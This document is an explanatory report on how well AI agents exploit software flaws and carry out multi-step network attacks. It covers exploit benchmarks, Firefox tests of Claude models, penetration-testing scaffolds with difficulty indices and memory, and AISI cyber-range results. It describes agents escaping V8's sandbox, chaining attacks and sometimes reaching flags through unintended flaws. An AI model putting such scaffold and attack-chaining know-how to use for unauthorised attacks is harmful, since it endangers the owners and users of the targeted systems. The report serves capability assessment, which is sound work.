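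Some flaws may never yield an exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place. They believe it would be hard to do anything useful with this flaw. An agent that triggers such a flaw may fail to exploit it because the flaw is too limited, even if the agent is skilled.

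### A cycle of guesses and tests

To debug a failed attempt, the tester lists the possible causes, runs a test whose result would depend on which one is right, and revises the list. Tidemark's reply could come from a repaired flaw, a mistake of her own, a filter or a busy service. If that reply is equally likely under each explanation, it doesn't help her tell them apart.

She can install her own copy of Tidemark 4.2 and try the published method there. If it fails, she is probably making a mistake. If it works, she can make her copy more like the company's, first by moving the documents and then by switching off the preview feature. She should change one thing at a time so she knows which change mattered. With four possible causes and two outcomes per test, she needs at least two tests to identify the right cause, and more if the tests split the list unevenly. Her own copy also lets her read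 the service's logs, which she can't see on the company's machine.

A crash is only slightly more informative than Tidemark's message. It shows that something went wrong, but the damage may have happened long before the program stopped. Some flaws don't cause a crash at all. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) studies V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Part of V8 translates JavaScript into machine instructions while a page runs. Flaws there tend to produce wrong instructions without an obvious memory error, so the usual crash detectors miss them.

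*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains why the kernel, the core of an operating system, is even harder. Other processes use the same memory, which makes its layout hard to predict. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control. A crash leaves little to examine afterwards.

Agents can sometimes debug failed exploits well. In one example, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a developers' version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. The agent confirmed the difference, then worked out that the kind of object in the input mattered and the particular value did not. It built a new input that made the normal version read memory it should not, and checked the returned data to confirm this. When a direct attempt to read the secret file failed, it found a longer route that let it run its own code. The researchers had switched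 off several of V8's protections, and the agent failed when they switched them back on.

### Where agents stop in CTF challenges

In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama recorded how far agents got before failing. They used 28 CTF challenges from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. Each had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge. Two people with at least five years' experience in binary exploitation read the logs of failed runs and marked the last stage the agent completed.

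| Stage reached in at least one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned a memory address it needed | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The agents had found the flaw in 26 of the 29 cases where they failed to solve a challenge. The biggest drop came at the third stage, learning a memory address. Operating systems use a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places parts of a program at random positions in memory each time it starts, and an attacker often has to discover those positions first. The stages do not always come in this order, since GPT-5.3 built a primitive in one more challenge than it learned an address in.

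The first common pattern was skipping a stage. In one challenge, GPT-5.3 used the flaw to take control of where the program would go next, but it had not found a valid address to send it to. The program crashed, and the agent had to redesign its exploit from the beginning and ran out of time. This failure resembles that of Ryle's chess player, since the need to defeat ASLR is textbook knowledge that the model had very probably encountered.

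In the second pattern, an early step silently damaged something that later steps needed. Claude Opus 4.6 triggered a flaw correctly, but doing so corrupted the program's records of which memory was free, and everything it tried afterwards failed. The agent did not recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach. The retries gave it no information about the cause because they tested the later steps, while the problem was in the first one. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest making agents inspect the program's memory after each stage, for example with a debugger.

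Doubling the time limit on unsolved challenges raised the number solved from 11 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 16 to 23 for GPT-5.3. On eight of the hardest challenges, giving each agent the logs of its own failed attempts raised the success rate per attempt from 2% to 26%. The second result is good evidence about debugging because the logs contained no outside help and the agents used them to correct their strategy.

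The poster's conclusion that ASLR remains an effective barrier even when agents have more time seems too strong, since GPT-5.3 solved 82% of the challenges with two hours each, although some of the extra successes may have come from having another try. The challenges are also smaller than real software, so their flaws were probably easier to find.

### Firefox: 22 flaws and two exploits

Anthropic saw the same divide in a real product. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for new flaws in the browser. The model reported its first after 20 minutes and had found 22 vulnerabilities by the end, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

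The team then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found, and counted an attempt as a success only if the exploit read and wrote a file on the target. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that it was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but wrote in March 2026 that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

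A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced working exploits 181 times in the same kind of test and gained partial control of the program another 29 times. According to the system card Anthropic released with the model, it started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and had five attempts at each category, 250 in all. It had to decide which crashes were worth pursuing, then build an exploit that copied a secret file.

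Partial control earned half marks. *Firefox 147*, a page that transcribes the system card's charts, lets readers compare the models on both partial and full control.

| Model | Partial control or better | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |

The percentages match the published counts, since 72.4% of 250 is 181 and 84.0% is 210. They also show that Opus 4.6 got partway in about 36 attempts, in addition to its two successes.

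Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes used the same two flaws, which it picked out regardless of which crash it started from. Across this test and a version without those two flaws, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. Reliability improved far more than the number of flaws exploited.

Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model identified those two as the best candidates but could not turn them into primitives, and explored other flaws only when those two were removed. If so, it started in a sensible place but did not move on when its attempts failed.

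Anthropic left out some of Firefox's protections, which limits what all of these results show. The tests ran Firefox's JavaScript engine in a setup that imitated part of the browser, without the sandbox that confines the damage if an attacker takes over that part. Ben Asher and colleagues say that Firefox's other defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's exploits. Mythos Preview's 181 successes came under the same conditions, so they do not show that it could take over a Firefox user's computer.

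Carlini and colleagues separately report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes. That would be much stronger evidence, but they could not publish the details while the flaws were unpatched. Instead, they published digital fingerprints of the files, which will let others confirm later that Anthropic had them in April 2026. They acknowledge that the fingerprints don't prove what the files contain.

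### What stage-by-stage scoring adds

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, with V8's protections left on, and records how far each model gets. The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the repair, so the benchmark hardly tests the ability to find flaws. Each agent had three attempts of 300 turns per flaw, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one action.

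The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. Programs check each capability, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming it. For example, to test whether an exploit can read any memory, the grader hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test with a different memory layout each time, so the exploit can't rely on an address that worked before. For five of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each point in at least one of three attempts. Much of the difficulty is in escaping V8's own sandbox, which surrounds the memory that a web page's JavaScript uses.

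| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

A pass-or-fail test of whether a model can run its own code through an exploit would give the first four models the same score of zero. But Haiku 4.5 could rarely trigger a flaw, while GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox twice and, on one flaw, took control of where the program went next. In the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.5 used that flaw to run its own code, and the last column alone would not have shown how close it was to doing so.

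A test that counts a crash as success does not measure what an agent can do after the crash. When crashes count as success, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, which looks like a modest difference between two strong models. CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents had to crash the vulnerable version of a program, measures roughly the same ability.

Four of the nine models usually stalled after triggering the flaw, and another four at the edge of the sandbox. A shortage of turns doesn't seem to explain most of these failures, because the models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. Mythos Preview completed 18 of the tasks under the same limits, so those tasks were not impossible. It had its first primitives on those flaws within about 40 turns and needed between 110 and 200 to finish.

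Persistence affects the scores too. In a second set of runs, the software reminded agents to submit their work for grading and prompted them to continue if they stopped early. GPT-5.5 then built a primitive inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, but about three times as many of its attempts ended in technical failures.

Stage scores can overstate what an agent can do. ExploitBench combines the best results of three attempts, and an agent can demonstrate each capability in a separate submission, so reaching a high tier below the last one may not mean that the capabilities work together. The agent can also ask the grader which capabilities it has achieved, as often as it likes. The tester has no such help with Tidemark. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when another tool can check its work, so some of the success in benchmarks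 may depend on feedback that a live target would not give.

*ReproBench* (2026) scores agents on 30 published flaws across six phases, worth a total of 100 points. A language model awards points only for work that the agent has left behind as evidence. This method can cover tasks that no simple program could check, but the scores depend on the model's judgement. The total can also hide where an agent failed. Two agents with 50 points may have failed in different phases, so an assessor should keep the scores for each phase.

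### Turning the protections back on

ExploitGym is larger and more directly tests the step from triggering a flaw to exploiting it. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code and retrieves a secret flag. Wang and colleagues first gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours with standard protections switched off. They then reran the successful tasks with the protections on.

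| Model | Exploits without protections | Of these, exploits with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Protections stopped 71% of the exploits by Mythos Preview and 82% of those by GPT-5.5. They mattered less for Mythos Preview in V8, where it still exploited 17 of 38 flaws. Testing without protections can therefore overestimate what a model could do to an up-to-date system, by an amount that varies with the model and the type of software.

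Even without protections, Mythos Preview failed to exploit 83% of the flaws. Some of these may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has working exploits for all the tasks. The models solved 239 tasks across all experiments, including some with a six-hour limit. With the longer limit, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

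Some models solved fewer tasks because they gave up early. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved seven, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Some of the flaws it abandoned may have been unexploitable, but other models exploited far too many of them for that to fully explain its result.

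Agents often captured the flag through a different flaw from the one they were supposed to use, and Wang and colleagues did not count those attempts as successes. Counting them would raise Mythos Preview to 226 and GPT-5.5 to 210, removing most of the difference between the two. The stricter count is better for judging whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, while the larger one is better for judging what the agent could do to a system.

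Academic researchers designed both benchmarks, but the results for Claude models are not fully independent. Anthropic ran all the Claude models in ExploitBench and supplied the transcripts, which Lee and Brumley checked. It also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym, several of whose authors work for AI companies. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts.

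### Has the gap closed?

The gap has narrowed considerably for the strongest models, at least when they start from an already identified flaw. In ExploitBench, with V8's protections on, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 37 flaws it triggered. Cheng and colleagues count 21 of 41 when they include runs with reminders. In one case, the model built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time, using a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and dismissed as too complex. Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one attempt.

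An attacker using these exploits would still need to escape the browser's outer sandbox to take over someone's computer, because controlling V8 is roughly like controlling one browser tab.

The gap looks much wider when the model has to find the flaw itself. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the lowest two steps but gained full control of only ten programs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines from the computer they run on, but could not write a working exploit for it.

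Models have also become better at finding flaws, so their ability to exploit flaws can improve and still lag behind their ability to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found earlier.

Later models differ from one another in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes the two as nearly equal at finding flaws. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* notes that on the Firefox test, Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5 but far fewer full ones. By thezvi's reading, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym but fell behind when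 both had six hours instead of two.

The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on the Firefox test, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. An assessor who tested only how well Opus 5 and Mythos 5 find flaws would have rated them about equally dangerous.

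## Recovering from errors and keeping a plan over many steps

An attacker can be good at every step of an attack and still usually fail to complete it. Suppose an attack chain has 20 steps, the attacker has a 90% chance at each, and a single failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of finishing is

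0.9²⁰ = 12%.

A second try after each failure would raise the success rate to 99% for each step and 82% for the whole chain. But the attacker has to notice a failure before retrying. If *p* is the chance that a try succeeds and *d* is the share of failures that the attacker notices, a step with one possible retry succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*.

| Failures noticed | Success at each step | Success over 20 steps |
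|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 94.5% | 32% |
| Nine in ten | 98.1% | 68% |
| All | 99% | 82% |

On these assumptions, more retries would hardly help an attacker who notices only half of their mistakes. Unlimited retries would raise the chance of finishing from 32% to just 34%, because any unnoticed mistake would still end the attack. An attacker who made half as many mistakes but never retried would have a 36% chance, so noticing half of the mistakes helps nearly as much as avoiding half of them.

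The tester in the Tidemark example copied the address of the wrong machine and didn't notice. The replies all looked normal, so she had no reason to check the address.

### Where real attacks break the assumptions

Steps are rarely equally hard. If 19 steps always succeed and one succeeds 12% of the time, the agent finishes 12% of the time, and retrying that step once raises this only to 23%. A low completion rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent is slightly unreliable at every step or usually fails at one.

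Failures also tend to repeat. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice on the same 104 web challenges with GPT-5. Codex solved 70 each time. If the failures had been random, the second run should have solved about two-thirds of the 34 challenges the first had missed, but it solved only 11, about a third. Some challenges were evidently much harder for Codex than others, so a second try helped less than it would have if failures were random.

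A wrong belief about one machine can cause later steps that depend on it to fail, while obtaining an administrator's password can make several planned steps unnecessary. A real network may also offer more than one route. Two independent routes, each with a 12% chance of success, would give the attacker about a 23% chance overall.

Retries can also cause new problems. Repeated wrong passwords may lock an account, and a failed exploit may crash the service it targeted. The calculation shows how much error recovery can matter, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will finish a particular attack.

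### Why long attempts fail

Deng and colleagues divided the 200 failed traces discussed earlier, which came from five penetration-testing agents, into two groups. They attributed 42% to capability gaps, such as a missing tool, poor instructions or not knowing how to use a tool. They attributed the other 58% to failures of planning or of keeping track of the attack. An agent might commit to one route too early, misjudge when it had enough information to attack, or lose something it had learned earlier.

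The mix of failures depended on the length of the task. Capability gaps were the main problem in short web challenges, while planning failures were the main problem on GOAD, a simulated company network with five machines. This fits the earlier result that better tool interfaces and documentation helped an agent with the web challenges but not on the company network, since an agent that keeps choosing the wrong route gains little from knowing its tools better.

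The two groups are harder to separate in individual cases. For example, the older PentestGPT agent kept trying to unscramble passwords and missed a way around the login. Repeated failure led its successor to look for alternatives, and it found the workaround in documentation. An assessor could reasonably blame the older agent's failure on its persistence with one approach or on missing knowledge.

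According to Deng and colleagues, the planning failures all happen because agents can't tell how hard a route is while they are on it. An agent that doesn't know whether 3 or 30 steps remain has little basis for giving up. Human testers don't know in advance how hard a route will be either, but they get a sense of it as they work from signals such as how many exploits have already failed.

### A number for difficulty

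Deng and colleagues built those signals into a system that they called PentestGPT v2 in the first version of their paper and Excalibur in a later one. It keeps a tree of possible routes and gives each a difficulty index:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*).

All four parts run from 0 to 1:

- *H* is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled so that the shortest open route gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
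- *E* is the average strength of the evidence along the route, using the confidence scores described earlier, in which a matching version number gets 0.5 and a working password gets 1.0.
- *C* is how full the model's context window is. The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once.
- *S* is the share of attempts on this route that have succeeded, adjusted so that one or two results don't push it to an extreme.

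The agent gathers more information when a route scores above 0.6 and attacks when it scores below 0.3. Between those scores, the model chooses what to do. The agent drops a route that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

Suppose, using made-up values, that an agent has only Tidemark's greeting to go on (*E* = 0.5), the route is of medium length (*H* = 0.5), the context window is 20% full, and *S* is 0.5. The index is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.44, so the model decides. If the agent had a working password and were on the shortest route, the index would be 0.14 and the agent would attack.

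The model's estimates of remaining steps were inaccurate, off by 4.2 steps on average in a pilot study of 50 traces. But they ranked routes from short to long fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect), so the index uses scaled values.

The system also keeps a database outside the conversation of the machines, services, passwords, open sessions and flaws it has found. When a new password turns up, the agent reconsiders abandoned routes that might now work. Such a record would have helped the tester who had forgotten a password by the time she reached Tidemark's second machine, two days after finding it.

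Deng and colleagues measured the effect of these parts by adding them one after another to an agent built on GPT-5.2.

| Version | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Company network machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With search tree and difficulty index | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

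The last column supports the idea that planning and memory limit agents on long tasks, although the gain at each step was only one machine. The full system took over the same four machines in all three trials. Because the parts were added cumulatively, the table can't show what memory would add by itself or separate the index's effect from the tree's. In another test, on the machines used to tune the system, the agent completed 73.8% of subtasks when the index helped choose routes and 68.4% when it didn't, so the index seems to contribute something. Its exact weights mattered less, since equal weights gave 71.2%.

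The new system changed course after following a route for an average of 5.1 steps, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It also went back to an earlier point more often, 34% of the time compared with 8%. In a 2025 online competition whose solutions were not yet public, it gained control of 10 of 13 new machines, but neither of the two in the hardest category.

An agent that gives up sooner may abandon a route that would have worked. One practice machine ran a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the protocol, failed three times and dropped the route, which was the only way in. Repeated failure alone doesn't tell an agent whether a route is hopeless or needs a new idea. On the company network, the agent worked out the right attack on the fifth machine but ran out of tokens before carrying it out. A larger token budget might have been enough.

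### When the context window fills up

Deng and colleagues also tested directly whether models lose track as their context window fills. They wrote 50 instructions typical of a penetration test, such as finding a password in earlier output and trying it, and placed varying amounts of realistic tool output before each one. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. In the failures beyond 40%, models most often ignored relevant earlier information, but they also invented tool output or ran plausible but wrong commands. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old, and newer ones may cope better.

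One remedy is to replace the agent before its context window fills up. In *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues based their system, CHAP, on the way people hand over work between shifts. A model condenses the session into a short note covering the network map, open sessions, and everything the agent has tried. A fresh agent then continues from this note and any earlier ones. The agent can ask for a handover, and one happens automatically when the context exceeds 30,000 tokens.

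GPT-5.1 Codex mini attempted 11 challenges based on real vulnerabilities, twice with CHAP and twice without it. In each run, the agent solved four challenges with CHAP and three without it. Across both runs, each version solved five different challenges. One additional success per run is far too little to show that handovers make agents more capable.

The savings were clearer, with the average cost per challenge falling by about a third, from $1.02 to $0.69. Nearly all of the savings came from failed attempts. Successful attempts cost slightly more with CHAP and took about 102 rounds instead of 82. Vangeli and colleagues think this is because the notes leave out details and the new agent needs time to reorient itself.

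This wasn't much of a test of long operations. Each challenge had a single target machine, and successful attempts needed only one handover on average. The automatic limit was under a tenth of the model's 400,000-token window, so many handovers may have come too early. Vangeli and colleagues did not compare their handover notes with the summaries that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code already write when their windows are nearly full.

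### Specialised systems against general coding agents

Deng and colleagues argue that planning failures are largely the same whichever model an agent uses, and that better models alone will not remove them. Their evidence is that four other specialised systems took over at most two of GOAD's five machines, whether they ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3. Letting the models reason for longer never gained any system more than one additional machine. But the three models were about equally advanced, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a much stronger one would perform.

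*Baselines Before Architecture* compares specialised systems with general coding agents on the 104 web challenges that Deng and colleagues used. Codex, one of the general agents, could write programs, run them, read the results and try again, but it had no attack tree, separate memory or library of attack methods. Being able to write and run programs may already provide some of what a specialised system adds, since a program can store a session key in a variable for later steps.

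| Model | Codex, average of two runs | Specialised system with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85% (PentestGPT v2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | none reported |

In Deng and colleagues' own comparison using GPT-5.2, the full PentestGPT v2 solved 31 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent, but only about five more than Codex. The five-point lead is based on the best of PentestGPT v2's three runs, which scored 85%. Its average was 83%, about three points ahead of Codex. An ordinary coding agent therefore achieved most of the improvement that the specialised parts brought to a basic agent on these tasks.

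Codex with GPT-5.5 also passed the 91% that PentestGPT v2 had reached in its best run with Opus 4.5. It solved 89 of the 104 challenges for at most $0.75 each, which had been GPT-5's limit, so a larger budget doesn't fully explain its improvement over GPT-5. Without the challenges that cost more than $0.75, it would have scored below 91%.

One specialised system, MAPTA, which divides the work between several agents, did beat Codex by nearly ten points with GPT-5, and it cost less, at $0.21 per challenge instead of $0.27. Much of the expense comes from agents persisting with routes that don't work. With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.15 on a successful attempt and $0.51 on a failed one. With GPT-5.5, the figures were $0.44 and $3.47. An agent that recognised hopeless routes earlier would save a lot of money, even if it solved no more challenges.

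Codex solved fewer challenges with extra security instructions than with its normal instructions. With a detailed security prompt, it solved six fewer in the first run and 12 fewer in the second. It also solved fewer across two runs with a second version of the prompt. Telling this agent more about how to attack was no substitute for a better model, although two prompts are a small sample.

All of these comparisons are approximate. The study took the specialised systems' scores from their own papers and had to repair about 40 of the challenges before running Codex. The challenges are also public, so models may have seen descriptions of them in training. A bigger problem for the claim about planning is that each challenge has one target. According to Deng and colleagues, planning matters least in short tasks like these.

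### The 32-step range

AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, is a better test of planning. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI originally ran it. A standard agent alternated between reasoning and action, using ordinary security tools and some additional ones. Attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, and the scaffold condensed the context so that long runs could continue. The paper mentions no difficulty index or attack tree.

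AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of an attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six.

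If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would require 96.3% success at each step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. A model could therefore double its completion rate by improving about two percentage points per step. With ten attempts each, though, the difference between three and six completions could also be due to chance.

The steps probably weren't equally hard. The overall average in the April test was 22 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. If the steps had been equally hard, those attempts would have stopped after about 12 on average. Mythos Preview may have been getting stuck at particular points fairly late in the attack, but seven attempts are too few to establish this.

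The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts, half as often as it finished the 32-step attack. The first version got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before reaching the industrial equipment.

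These results are strong evidence against the claim that planning failures persist however good the model is. AISI gave the models a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and stronger ones got further and eventually finished. Better scaffolds may still help a given model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 as a team of agents in a specialised security scaffold, and it succeeded in both a military and a company exercise when nobody defended the network. But those networks differed from AISI's, and the company's had default and reused passwords, so the scaffold may not be why it succeeded.

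Results also depend on budget. Models kept making progress on The Last Ones as they used more tokens, up to the token limit. In Deng and colleagues' study, a typical attempt on the five-machine network cost $28.50, while 100 million tokens on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Some failures that look like bad planning in cheaper tests may happen because the run ended too soon.

### Zero Energy

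The newest range results come from Zero Energy, the hardened network. According to AISI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the network "was solved the first time we used it". The fastest run took just over five hours.

The exact number of steps in the attack is unknown because AISI did not design the attack. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and according to Help Net Security, the models combined what they learned from different systems. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, the low end of the range consistent with its results, an attack with 20 independent steps would require a 98.8% success rate at each step, including any retries. These models must have either made very few serious mistakes or noticed and repaired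 most of them.

Long runs are not expensive. Help Net Security gives median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur reports that the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up solutions. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But nobody was responding to the attack, so the models could make an easily detected mistake and try again.

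### Why an agent stalls

Weaker models still stop partway through multi-step attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks that test individual skills. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and ended up about level with the older Opus 4.5. It might have lost track of the attack, or the next step might have needed a skill that the short tasks didn't test. AISI says the step counts can't show which explanation is right.

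Mythos Preview also did better on separate tasks than on a chain of them. AISI found that it always solved the six longest separate challenges, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. Yet it finished the 20-hour range only six times in ten, even with a far larger token budget. Being able to work on one hard problem for a long time evidently doesn't guarantee success when many results have to fit together, though six tasks is a small sample.

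An assessor could investigate a stall like GLM-5.2's by starting a fresh agent at step 12 with a short list of everything the earlier steps obtained. If the fresh agent continues without trouble, the original agent had probably lost something on that list or was following a bad plan. If the fresh agent gets stuck in the same place, it more likely lacks a skill or a fact needed there. The assessor can then tell which is missing by supplying the information, as in the tests that include a description of the flaw.

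Another check is to measure each step separately and multiply the success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of 32 steps 98% of the time when it starts with everything it needs. If the steps were independent, it should finish the whole attack about 52% of the time. If it finishes only 10% of the time, the difference comes from something the separate tests leave out, such as the agent forgetting passwords it had found or not noticing its early mistakes.

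## How much attack know-how is already written down

When an agent stalls partway through an attack, it may lack know-how that somebody has published, which a model can learn from its training text. It may instead lack know-how that nobody has bothered to publish, which a model may be able to work out by trying things on a copy of the target. Or it may lack know-how that nobody could put into words, which would probably be the most lasting obstacle.

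### What public text contains and leaves out

People write about computer attacks for different readers, and the gaps in each kind of text mostly follow from its purpose.

| Kind of text | What it usually contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability descriptions | The affected versions and the type of flaw | How to set up the software and trigger the flaw |
| Proof-of-concept programs | A demonstration that worked for its author | What it assumes about the target, and what the author tried first |
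| Technique catalogues | Names and definitions of attackers' methods | When to choose one method over another |
| Tool manuals | Options and output formats | Which tool suits the situation, and when to distrust it |
| Competition write-ups | A route to the solution of one challenge | Most of the dead ends, and why the author chose this route |
| Recorded sessions | Commands and results, including failures | The reasons, unless the person explained them at the time |

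Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, count over 40,000 vulnerability descriptions in the main US database for 2025 alone. They point out that advisories exist to warn administrators to update their software, and that people often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons. An administrator who reads the Tidemark advisory needs to know which version to replace, but not how to open somebody else's documents.

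Catalogues and manuals cover methods and tools in general, so the reader has to work out what suits a particular machine. Zhou and colleagues see a similar problem in instructions for AI agents, where experts often don't state explicitly when a step applies or what it needs from earlier steps.

Write-ups from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions come closer to explaining how someone carried out an attack. Players publish them after the event to show how they solved a challenge. Many include commands and some debugging, but the author already knows the answer by then and has little reason to describe hours of failed attempts.

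Recordings preserve failed attempts best, but recordings of people are scarce, and some projects keep only the successful attempts. Failures can be worth keeping. Fujiwara and colleagues' agents did far better on hard challenges once they had the logs of their own failed attempts. AI agents now produce such logs in every test, along with their stated reasoning, so the public record of failed attempts may grow.

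### Reproducing flaws from public reports

Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, tested how well skilled readers could reproduce software flaws from public reports. Five analysts with experience of writing exploits tried to reproduce each of 368 flaws in Linux software that let an attacker tamper with a program's memory. To reproduce a flaw, they had to trigger it and crash the program, but they did not have to exploit it.

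The analysts followed a fixed procedure so the results would depend more on the quality of the reports than on the analysts' ingenuity. If a report left something out, they used an obvious default, such as installing the software in the standard way. If they could not find a proof of concept, they counted the attempt as a failure.

A single source was rarely enough to reproduce a flaw. Using one of the five most-cited websites at a time, the analysts reproduced between 4.5% and 43.8% of the flaws that site covered. When they read everything the official entries led to, they reproduced 62.5% of the flaws that had an entry. They reproduced only 25.6% of the flaws without one. Overall, they reproduced 202 of the 368 flaws (54.9%) in about 1,600 hours of work.

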